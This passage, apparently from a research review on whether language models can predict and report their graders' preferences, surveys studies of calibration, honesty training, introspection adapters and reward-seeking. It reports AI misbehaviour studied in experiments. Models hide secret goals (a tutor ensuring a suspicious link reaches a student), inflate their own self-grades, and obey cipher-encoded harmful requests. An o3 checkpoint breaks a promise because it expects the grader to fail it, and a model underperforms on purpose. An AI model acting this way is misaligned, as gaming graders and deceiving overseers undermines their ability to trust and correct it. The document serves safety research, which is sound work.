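The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of success. The remaining p² grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Some other penalties can reward a wrong answer more than a plausible one. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer with an even chance of being correct earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

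On questions that require combining several passages, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. The two models were about equally accurate. On six other sets of questions, the gaps were 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 without it. A stated confidence is a prediction of the grader's verdict, but this grader only checks whether the answer is correct, so a model can predict the verdict well without knowing anything else about the grader.

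Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to open-ended answers, which have no single correct version. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, ended each answer with five predicted scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 was the judge. Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, alternates two phases. In the first, GRPO trains the model on the reward

r = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (1 − MAE/9)²

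where quality is the judge's average score for the first three attributes, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the squared expression is the agreement measure described earlier, based on the mean absolute error (MAE). A prediction in the wrong format earns −1, however good the answer. In the second phase, the researchers replace the model's predictions with the judge's actual scores and train the model to reproduce only those digits. They select the examples so that very low and very high scores are well represented.

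The table shows agreement on four sets of test prompts. The "reward only" version is RLCR adapted to this task, and it used about 5,000 prompts instead of 160. The "labels only" version had no reinforcement learning updates.

| Test prompts | Untrained | Reward only | Labels only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
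| Arena-Hard | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| WildBench | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The full method reduced the average error by between 0.25 and 0.66 points, and the quality of the answers stayed the same or improved slightly. A second model, Llama-3-8B-Base, started lower but also improved on every set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability was largely present before training, which only needed to bring it out. The use of only 160 prompts seems to support this conclusion, but there was more training than that number suggests. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt in each of 15 cycles, so the judge scored up to 19,200 answers.

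### How well would a constant guess do?

The conclusion also depends on what counts as a good prediction by an untrained model. Zhang and colleagues compare theirs with random guessing, which is easy to beat. Guessing the same five scores for every answer would be harder to beat. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well that would do, but *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the statistics needed for a rough estimate. In that dataset, people scored answers from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes, and the judge's instructions refer to these scores after doubling.

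After doubling, the standard deviations are 2.54, 2.54, 1.30, 1.40 and 1.51, with an average of 1.86. Someone who always guesses each attribute's median will miss by no more than one standard deviation on average. The agreement for that guess is therefore at least

(1 − 1.86/9)² ≈ 0.63

If the scores followed a bell curve, a constant guess would reach about 0.70. The untrained model reached 0.63 on these prompts. It was probably no better than a constant guess, and could well have been worse, unless the judge's scores for the model's answers varied much more than the human scores did. This weakens the claim that the model could already predict the judge's scores.

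Two printed examples fit this reading. The untrained model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle and gave itself scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. It gave itself the same five scores for poor advice about a crashing program. The judge gave the first answer a 1 for correctness and the second a 2.

The trained model's 0.73 is only somewhat more convincing. The model predicted a 5 for the helpfulness of its own advice about the crash, and the judge gave the same score. Its predictions were also fairly accurate for answers with very low or very high scores, which a constant guess could not achieve.

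Zhang and colleagues also report that the judge's score was among the untrained model's five most probable digits 77% of the time on the HelpSteer2 prompts, compared with 50% for five digits picked at random. A fixed list of the judge's five most common scores would also beat 50%, so the 77% needs to be compared with that baseline too.

### Did it learn about one judge?

To see whether the improvement was specific to GPT-5.4, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score the same answers. Averaged over the four sets, agreement rose by 0.085 with GPT-5.4, 0.106 with Claude and 0.071 with Gemini. The largest gain was with Claude, a judge the model had never trained on. If the model had mainly learned GPT-5.4's peculiarities, it should have improved most at predicting GPT-5.4's scores.

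The most likely explanation is that the model became better at recognising generic quality. It may also have learned a little about GPT-5.4, but an experimenter can't detect this when the judges score so similarly. Planting a quirk in GPT-5.4's scoring, such as two extra points for answers about rivers, would have made it detectable. The experimenter could then have checked whether the model's predictions rose for those answers, and whether they were too high for Claude and Gemini.

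### The labels can teach the rule

Even that result would be hard to interpret, because the training showed the model its judge's scores. Suppose an experimenter gives the river assistant 1,000 travel answers labelled with its grader's scores, and it then correctly predicts the scores of new answers. A model that the river grader had never trained could learn the same rule from those labels. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the same rule applies to them. This effect can be strong. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, the "labels only" version produced nearly the whole improvement without any reinforcement learning.

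The remedy is to teach the skill of reporting with some hidden rewards and test it on others whose scores never appeared as labels. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a formal version of this design for learned behaviours. Each trained model has weights

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

where θ₀ stands for the weights of a shared starting model and τᵢ for the changes that training made. A single add-on, or adapter, learns from many examples, each consisting of a trained model, a question about it and the correct answer. The researchers then attach the adapter to a trained model that wasn't among the examples.

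For grader prediction, the experimenter could choose 20 features and train two policies on each, one with a bonus for the feature and one with a penalty. They would then train the adapter on the 30 policies for 15 of the features and test it on the other ten policies. In the adapter's training data, the same pair of answers has opposite labels for the two policies trained on the same feature. The adapter can't fit both labels by learning that graders like headings, so it has to use something that differs between the policies. If its predictions for the ten test policies are right much more than half the time, it can't have learned them from labels for those policies' features, because its training data included none. With the adapter attached to the starting model, accuracy should fall to about 50%. The experimenter would still need the earlier checks for habit.

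Some evidence suggests that reporting skills transfer in this way. Practice at reporting half of Plunkett and colleagues' random weights improved reports about the other half. *Introspection Adapters* used hundreds of models with known behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. For Qwen3 models whose behaviours were held out of the adapter's training, the share of correct descriptions with the adapter rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size, so most of these models had information that an ordinary question didn't bring out. On AuditBench, the adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

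Another result from the same work is less encouraging for grader prediction. The researchers trained nine models to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter attached, the models often reported that they no longer refused harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. The researchers explain that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. A grader's rule doesn't appear in a policy's outputs either, so with an adapter the travel assistant might report that it mentions rivers but say nothing about the bonus.

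An adapter trained only on models that have something to report can also produce false reports. One version described a hidden ability in 33.0% of its responses for two models that were hiding one, and in 15.8% for models that had other faults but weren't hiding an ability. An experimenter should therefore include control twins in the practice set, with "no preference" as the correct answer.

### When the prediction itself earns points

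Training can also make a model's predictions worse if a high prediction earns a reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Ting (2025) had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. The self-grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the models still graded themselves but were rewarded according to an outside measure.

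On news summaries, the self-grades exceeded the outside measure by about 0.92 when the self-grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Llama-3.1-8B's reward approached its maximum while its measured quality stayed at about 0.05. On arithmetic, where errors are obvious, the other model, Mistral-7B, still got about 75% of the answers right while inflating its self-grades.

Some of the 0.55 may come from an unfamiliar scale rather than overconfidence. The outside measure compared each summary's wording with a reference summary, and even Llama trained directly on this measure reached only about 0.20. A model that didn't know this could reasonably have predicted 0.7 for a decent summary.

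A reward for predictions should depend on how accurate they are, as it does in RLCR and Self-Evaluation Elicitation. A policy can still game this reward by writing answers whose scores are easy to predict. An experimenter can avoid this by finishing the policy's training first and then training only the predictions.

### Teaching a model to admit things

If the assistant knows the rule but won't state it, training it to be honest about an unrelated subject might be enough to get it to do so. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried this in *Spilling the Beans* with 385 school-level questions. They wrote two short conversations for each question, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. In both, the user asked whether the answer was true and the assistant replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers.

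They then gave the model four long tasks, each with instructions to pursue a secret second goal and never reveal it. In one task, it acted as a tutor and had to make sure the student received a suspicious link. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had hidden goals. The original model always denied having any. The trained model nearly always admitted to a hidden goal when it had one, and claimed to have one when it didn't in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

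The wrong answers in the training data were essential. When the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details on any task. GPT-4.1 was already honest about such mistakes, so training on the admissions alone had little to correct. When the data included wrong answers, learning to give them made the model less honest about them, and training on the admissions then reversed this. Experiments at Anthropic also suggest that the effects of honesty training can spread to new subjects. In one, the training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five new settings, three of which used models that researchers had trained to lie.

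Li and colleagues also used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training the model to call its wrong answers true, as it apparently believed, preserved much of the effect on hidden goals, while training it to correctly call them false mostly removed the effect. This matters for practice with hidden rewards, because if a policy never learned that its grader rewards headings, training it to report that rule would teach it to state something for which it has no evidence. The practice set should therefore include only policies whose behaviour shows that they learned their rule.

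Hidden goals in these tasks were easier to report than a hidden reward would be, because the model could read them in its instructions. Some of the admissions may also have been disobedience, since after training the model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues also point out that a model might learn an objective from examples without being able to put it into words, and honesty training wouldn't help with that.

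An easier way to test for withholding is to write the first words of the model's reply. When the researchers began Claude Sonnet 4's reply with a phrase like "My secret objective is", it gave every detail of the hidden goals. But when its instructions also supplied a harmless cover story, the model mentioned that story in at least 97% of trials.

### A reviewer inside the model

Dietz and colleagues looked for withheld knowledge about a grader in the open replication of Anthropic's objective-hiding model. Their method, Split Personality Training, adds an adapter that is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer. The reviewer can use information stored in the model that wrote the answers without influencing them.

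To make the training examples, the researchers collected answers to the same task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one meant to cause a fault such as flattery. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reviews with access to the instructions behind each answer. None of the examples contained the 52 planted flaws.

| Reviewer | Flawed answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
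| The replicated model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The replicated model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The same, without practice on topics related to exploiting rewards | 96.3% | 95.6% |

An early version of the work lacked the figures in the first row. A commenter gave the same review prompts to the replicated model without the adapter, and it didn't confess, so the wording of the prompts can't explain the result. But the ordinary Llama had no practice at reviewing, which may explain some of the gap between 46.1% and 96.6%. Training the same adapter on an ordinary Llama would show how much.

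The written reviews are better evidence of withheld knowledge than the percentages. In one, the model explained that its reward model favoured answers with a country's population in brackets. Many mentioned the fictional Oxford study, which no reader could have inferred from the answers. But the model had read about these flaws in documents, so the reviews show that training can recover withheld knowledge of a grader learned from text. No one has tested whether it could recover knowledge learned from scores.

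Dietz and colleagues also estimated how much such a reviewer relies on visible clues. They trained one Gemma model to review answers that Gemma had written and another to review answers by a Qwen model. They then swapped the instructions attached to the answers, so that a neutral answer appeared to follow the instructions meant to cause a fault, and vice versa. This reduced accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for Gemma's own answers and 4.5 for Qwen's. Gemma can't have memory of how Qwen reached its answers, so the researchers attribute 4.5 points to visible clues and the remaining 4.7 to self-knowledge. They call the split approximate, and other differences between the two sets of answers could have contributed to the gap.

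The reviewers detected invented statistics very poorly unless they had practised on such statistics. The researchers suspect that a model may invent a figure without internally representing it as false. If so, the model lacks the knowledge that the figure is false, and honesty training cannot reveal it.

### Confessions and the missing comparison

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5-Thinking to report on its own answers. After some training tasks, the model had to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it had followed them, and note any doubts. A judging model scored the report for accuracy. This score was separate from the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating didn't lower that reward.

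One of their experiments comes close to grader prediction. The model had to write lines with a set number of words, and a weak grader checked the count. The grader caught about half of the wrong counts at first, and fewer as the model learned to fool it. Over the same period, the share of wrong counts that the model confessed rose to about 100%. But the model was confessing that it had broken the instruction. The researchers didn't ask it whether the grader would notice, though that question would be easy to add and mark.

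Samuel Marks of Anthropic found it hard to tell whether confession training worked better than asking the original model to confess. The original model already confessed fairly well, and nothing in its training tasks seemed to encourage dishonest reports. Marks therefore doubted that the improvement came from greater honesty.

Two of the OpenAI researchers, Gabe Wu and Boaz Barak, replied that the tests used a different judging question from the one in training, so the model hadn't just learned to satisfy one judge. Marks accepted this and suggested that the model had become more thorough. Wu's check of the original model's faulty reports supports that view, because it found no deliberate omissions for training to correct. Wu thought the model might also have become more honest. On some tests, the trained model confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done.

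The word-count experiment had no comparison run without confession training. The OpenAI researchers expected confessions in such a run to be much less accurate, or at least not to improve. Marks expected no decline and perhaps some improvement, because in unpublished experiments, models that learned to exploit a grader had not become worse at recognising the exploit. If Marks is right, ordinary training on a flawed grader may teach a model something about the flaw that it can report when asked. The missing run would therefore test grader prediction as well as honesty.

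### Testing the diagnosis on known cases

An experimenter could also check whether the four tests identify the right cause by running them on policies built so that the cause is known. No published study appears to have done this for hidden rewards. A control twin with a random bonus could be the policy that never learned the rule. To build a policy that withholds its knowledge, the experimenter could take one that predicts its grader well and train it to give wrong answers about graders, using examples that involve other features and never mention rivers.

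It is harder to build a policy that has the knowledge but can't draw on it when questioned. The best candidate is probably a policy saved partway through training, when its behaviour already follows the rule but its reports are still poor. Someone who didn't know which policy was which would then run the tests. If training on unrelated mistakes improved only the policy trained to give wrong answers, and practice with other rewards also improved the partly trained one, the experimenter would have reason to trust the same tests on the river assistant.

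## What can a synthetic reward not show about real graders and motives?

Suppose the travel assistant passes every test so far and reliably predicts that its grader adds two points for mentioning a river. The experimenter still doesn't know whether the assistant mentions rivers to get those points, or whether it could predict the scores of a real reward model, whose preferences nobody wrote down.

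### Does the model want the points?

A model can know what a grader likes without acting on it. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, researchers who taught models false facts about graders report finding this by accident. Some of their models answered correctly when asked what the grader liked, but never mentioned it while working on a task. The researchers suspect that on harder coding tasks, a model concentrates on the task and doesn't think about graders.

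The facts were part of a July 2026 study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which measured motives without asking about them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour followed. They didn't use the prompt to change the belief, because a capable model may recognise a test. When they did try stating a conflict between grader and users in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style.

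They used synthetic documents instead. One copy of a model read that OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leadership prefers them)

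A positive gap means that the model's answers favour what the grader prefers. The documents never showed an AI model following anyone's preference, so the copies had no examples of this to imitate.

The documents include a rival authority because, when early trials described only one authority's wishes, models assumed that other authorities shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and used comprehensions.

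To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader, which seems reasonable. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its graders. Its average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points.

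The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint on documents, one for each combination of three matters of coding style, six pairings of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run against all three rivals (users, leadership and EU law). The gaps between those rivals changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

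Another test measured honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so believing that graders reward finishing changed its behavior little. Nearly all of the gap comes from the other copy, which became honest once it believed that graders reward honesty. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

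In one transcript, the late checkpoint reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, and that the grader would therefore fail it. It then broke the promise. The model predicted the grader's behavior unprompted and acted on that prediction, but the researchers chose this transcript for its clarity.

### How much does the study settle?

The rise over training is the strongest result. The absolute size of a gap is harder to interpret, because the documents could have favoured the grader by accident. A grader that checks coding style is more plausible than executives with a policy on quotation marks. But every checkpoint was given the same documents, so this bias would explain a constant gap better than a growing one. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints absorb documents better, or recall more because they reason for longer,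 and concluded that neither explains the rise.

The follow-up post describes other weaknesses. Training on documents produces a new model, while the conclusions concern the original, and the researchers never compared the two broadly on unrelated prompts. Document training can also produce unintended beliefs. In another experiment, the researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that it would lose abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It sometimes underperformed, but its reasoning showed that it believed it had already lost the abilities and could no longer do well, so someone who saw only the scores would have misread its motive.

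Even a perfect measurement would not fully identify the model's motive. A model might want approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid being modified, and the results fit both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The follow-up post suggests changing a different belief, namely whether graders can affect anything the model might want in the long run. A model that pleases graders only as a means to something else should lose interest in pleasing a grader it believes has no such power.

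The experimenter can use the hidden reward to check the travel assistant's predictions of its scores, but not its motives. To test motives, the experimenter could give one copy of the assistant documents saying that the grader likes mentions of rivers and users don't, and give a second copy documents saying the reverse. If the two copies mention rivers equally often, the assistant is probably acting out of habit, however well it predicts its scores. The experimenter would first have to check that the copies recall the documents while writing, because copies that had forgotten them would also mention rivers equally often.

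A model's motives can also distort its predictions. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. A reward-seeking assistant might likewise answer a question about its grader by saying whatever it thinks the questioner's own grader would reward. No published study appears to have measured both prediction and reward-seeking in the same models.

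### How do real graders differ from a written rule?

A real reward model has many weak preferences instead of one strong one. Suppose a grader's quality score has a standard deviation of 2, and 100 unrelated features, each present in half of all answers, add or subtract 0.2 points when present. Together the features account for 20% of the variation in scores, but each accounts for only 0.2%. By the formula in *MO-GRPO*, each feature's correlation with the advantage is about 0.04. A policy may learn a few of these features and miss the rest, even if it could easily learn a two-point bonus for rivers. An experimenter can imitate this by drawing 100 small weights at random, and then count how many the policy can report.

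A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so adding random noise to a written rule doesn't reproduce its errors. The noise was in the human labels, and training may have turned some of it into fixed preferences that make no sense. To imitate that, an experimenter would corrupt the labels and train a reward model on them, but would then no longer know everything the reward depends on.

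Real preferences also depend on context. Wang and colleagues looked for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models. It strongly preferred lists when users asked for a how-to guide, but not over a broad mixture of prompts. A written rule can also depend on context, for example by rewarding mentions of rivers only in answers about cities. The test then needs enough pairs from each context to show whether the policy has learned when the bonus applies or predicts it everywhere.

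Developers sometimes change graders during training. An experimenter can reproduce this, as Beigi and colleagues did by switching graders partway through a run, and could measure how quickly predictions catch up by reversing a rule at a known step. A subtler change happens when the grader stays the same but the policy's answers change and reach parts of the grader's scoring that earlier answers never reached. A reward model may score these new answers in many unexpected ways, while a short written rule leaves little room for this.

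Finally, real graders have flaws that nobody has named. Experimenters always know about the flaws they plant, though a colleague could plant one and keep it secret from whoever writes the questions. That would test whether an open question works without hints, but it wouldn't reproduce flaws that no person would think of.

A hidden reward is usually a quality score plus a bonus. The quality score normally comes from a reward model or a judging model, which has flaws of its own, so the experimenter knows what the bonus rewards but not everything the whole grader rewards. If the policy reports a preference that nobody planted, the experimenter should run the grader on matched pairs before calling the report a false alarm.

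### What flaws do real reward models have?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for known flaws and found some in every model. Four of the models were recent and close to the best available.

| Bias | Test | Result | Does a simple correction help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct maths answers, concise or padded | An older model favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it | Yes |
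| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure" placed before a correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average | Yes |
| Position | The correct option moved from place to place | Results differed by 2% to 28% | Yes, for some models |
| Agreement | The user suggests a wrong answer | The models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time | No |
| Familiar style | Scores compared with how typical a text is of a given language model | Correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models | No |

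The agreement test used only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the result. Given the length result, a policy that guessed that graders like long answers would be wrong about several of the newest reward models, whose developers had apparently overcorrected for that bias.

For the simple correction, the researchers averaged the reward model's internal activity for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and removed whatever lay along the resulting direction. This helps if the bias is roughly a separate quantity added to the score, as a planted bonus is. Agreement with the user is harder to separate from quality because users are often right, and the correction couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing the useful kind or causing other problems. A planted bonus therefore resembles the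 biases in the table that are easier to correct. An experimenter could get closer to the harder ones by rewarding agreement with the user whether or not the user is right.

Wang and colleagues searched for flaws without a predefined list. A language model read answers with their scores and proposed features that might explain the scores. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred the answers that had it and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred those that didn't. The most promising proposals then went through further rounds of variation. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them passed a strict test on new prompts.

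The search found that the reward model often scored an answer higher if it had three spaces between words. It started from a single sampled answer with a typing error, which led to tests of misspellings, then doubled words, then extra spaces. The reward model also gave higher scores to made-up details about events that never happened, while the judge preferred the version with those details only about 16% of the time.

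How much such a search misses is harder to establish, and the researchers' test with three planted features, described earlier, gives only a rough idea. The first round of the search proposed the "Sure" opening even when random noise almost hid the bonus. The researchers take this as a sign that the model wasn't relying strictly on the scores. It may have proposed a familiar habit of AI assistants. If so, the search's success with these three features would overstate how well it finds something like triple spacing.

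Wang and colleagues note that a policy may never learn some biases because it almost never writes the kind of text they affect. So if a policy didn't name the triple-space flaw, that wouldn't show that it can't learn about its grader from scores.

### Could a related model predict the grader without training?

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and it keeps some of that model's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible one-token answer. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships, such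 as "friends", lower. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

The underlying language models showed the same split in their word probabilities before they became reward models. The researchers also trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between the two families narrowed during training and was mostly gone after roughly 100,000 preference pairs. A similar experiment with a third family, Qwen, still showed a gap at that point.

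A policy that shares a base model with its reward model can pass a test of grader prediction without having learned anything from its scores. If both come from Llama, for example, the policy may correctly predict that "Freedom" outscores "Love" because it already found "Freedom" the likelier answer. A test that rewards a randomly chosen keyword doesn't have this problem, so success with synthetic rewards wouldn't reveal the problem in tests with real reward models.

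Testing the policy as it was before training would detect much of the effect. A more thorough experiment would train a Llama policy and a Gemma policy against each of two reward models, one from each family. If family resemblance explains the predictions, both Llama policies will favour "Freedom", whichever reward model trained them. Both policies trained with the Gemma-based reward model should shift toward "Love" if they learned from the scores. The experimenter would still have to rule out habit in the usual ways.

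### What can a fixed set of test answers miss?

Developers who find a bias in a reward model often try to remove it, then check the result on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score calculated from such a set can show whether the correction removed the bias or moved it elsewhere.

For example, suppose a grader gives two points for a river, one for a lake and none for a plain answer, and the developers remove the river bonus. They train two assistants with β set to 1. Before training, both assistants mention rivers in 20% of their answers. Assistant A never mentions lakes, while assistant B mentions them in another 20%. The formula for the optimal policy gives the shares below.

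| | Rivers, old grader | Rivers, corrected grader | Lakes, old grader | Lakes, corrected grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 65% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Assistant B | 56% | 15% | 21% | 40% |

For A, the correction works. For B, the share of answers with a lake nearly doubles, and the answers get worse overall if a pointless lake is more than about twice as harmful as a pointless river. The grader, the correction and the audit set are the same in both cases, so every audit score is the same. To tell the cases apart, one would also need to know what the assistant tended to write before training.

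The theorem is more general. It shows that four starting models can lead to four different outcomes even when the reward model, the correction, the true quality score, β and the audit set are the same. In the first case, quality improves and no other bias changes. In the second, quality improves but a different bias shifts. In the third, a bias shifts and quality doesn't improve, and in the fourth, the correction itself lowers quality. Even someone who knew the true quality of every audit answer couldn't tell the four cases apart.

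Lamparth and colleagues also produced the effect in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score. At the highest penalty, answers shrank from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed even with the penalty, so testing only with those would have missed the damage.

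A second theorem shows that the remedy is to compare policies trained with the old grader and the corrected one, measuring quality and the other suspected biases in their answers. This works only for biases that are already suspected. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported everything this requires.

The impossibility result doesn't directly apply to grader prediction. It concerns what training will do to a policy, whereas a prediction test measures whether the policy ranks given answers as the grader does. The experimenter can check this against the grader's scores for those answers. If the policy ranks 80% of the answer pairs correctly, the impossibility result doesn't make that figure ambiguous as a measure of accuracy on those pairs.

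Developers can go wrong by drawing wider conclusions from that number. Assistant B might correctly predict that the corrected grader no longer rewards rivers, and developers who asked only about rivers would think they had solved the problem. If they asked an open-ended question about what the grader rewards, the assistant could bring up lakes without being asked about them. A policy could also predict scores well for answers from an old test set but badly for the answers it writes now, so the test pairs should include recent answers from the policy itself, as well as answers by other models to control for familiarity.

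### A middle step: a real reward model that anyone can run

An experimenter could study a case between written rules and production graders by training a policy on a real, openly available reward model. Skywork-V2-8B would suit this because several teams have already documented its flaws. The experimenter would train the policy with GRPO, ask it which of two answers its grader would score higher, and then score both answers with the reward model to check the prediction. No published study appears to have done this with the necessary controls.

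Any judge of quality would find most of the pairs easy, so the useful ones are those on which reward models disagree. Suppose the experimenter trains one policy on Skywork-V2-8B and a control twin on another reward model, then tests both on pairs that the two reward models rank oppositely. If the first policy matches Skywork's ranking on 60% of these pairs and the twin does so on 45%, the 15-point difference must come from their training. The difference could still reflect a habit rather than knowledge of a grader, so the earlier checks are still necessary.

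A more specific test could use documented flaws. The experimenter could write pairs of responses that differ only in a hedge, an invented detail or triple spacing, and check how often the policy produced each feature during training. If the policy learned from scores, it should predict the effect of hedges better than that of triple spacing, since it has probably written many hedges and almost no triple spaces. The experimenter could also add one planted bonus to the reward model's score. If the policy can report the bonus but none of the documented flaws, it probably understands the question, so its failure would suggest that results from planted rewards don't transfer to real flaws.

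The experimenter could count misses against the documented list, but not against everything the reward model rewards. For an overall comparison, OpenAI has developed a method that describes a reward model from outside. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, introduced ARGO, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics, or written scoring guides. A judging model applies each rubric to pairs of answers. The rubric earns a higher score the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises

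E[D_KL(P_RM, P_judge)]

where P_RM is the reward model's probability of preferring one answer to the other, P_judge is the judge's probability when it uses the rubric, and the average is over pairs of answers.

For a reward model trained on the preferences of a general population of users, the rubrics were about 76% accurate on new pairs. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices were about 64% accurate, probably because individual choices are noisier. One of the best rubrics for this reward model rated concrete answers highly "even if minor inaccuracies", and listed a preference for accepting the user's premise and sounding confident. In a separate test on web pages, a reward model gave the higher score to an attractive page with broken buttons.

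The policy's free descriptions of its grader can be compared with ARGO's rubric. The experimenter could ask the policy what its grader rewards, turn the answer into a rubric, and test it with the same judge and pairs used for ARGO's. The judge should also do the task without a rubric, to show how much of its accuracy comes from judging general quality. If the judge scored 62% without a rubric, 66% with the policy's description and 76% with ARGO's rubric, the policy's description would have helped, but developers who can run their reward model would do better with ARGO.

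The policy's description could still be useful if it named something that ARGO's rubric omits. ARGO writes one rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge can be too coarse, and it can learn only from the pairs it is given. The policy has received scores for many thousands of its own answers, including late ones that exploit the grader in ways an older set of pairs may not contain. The experimenter could test each extra claim by running the reward model on matched pairs.
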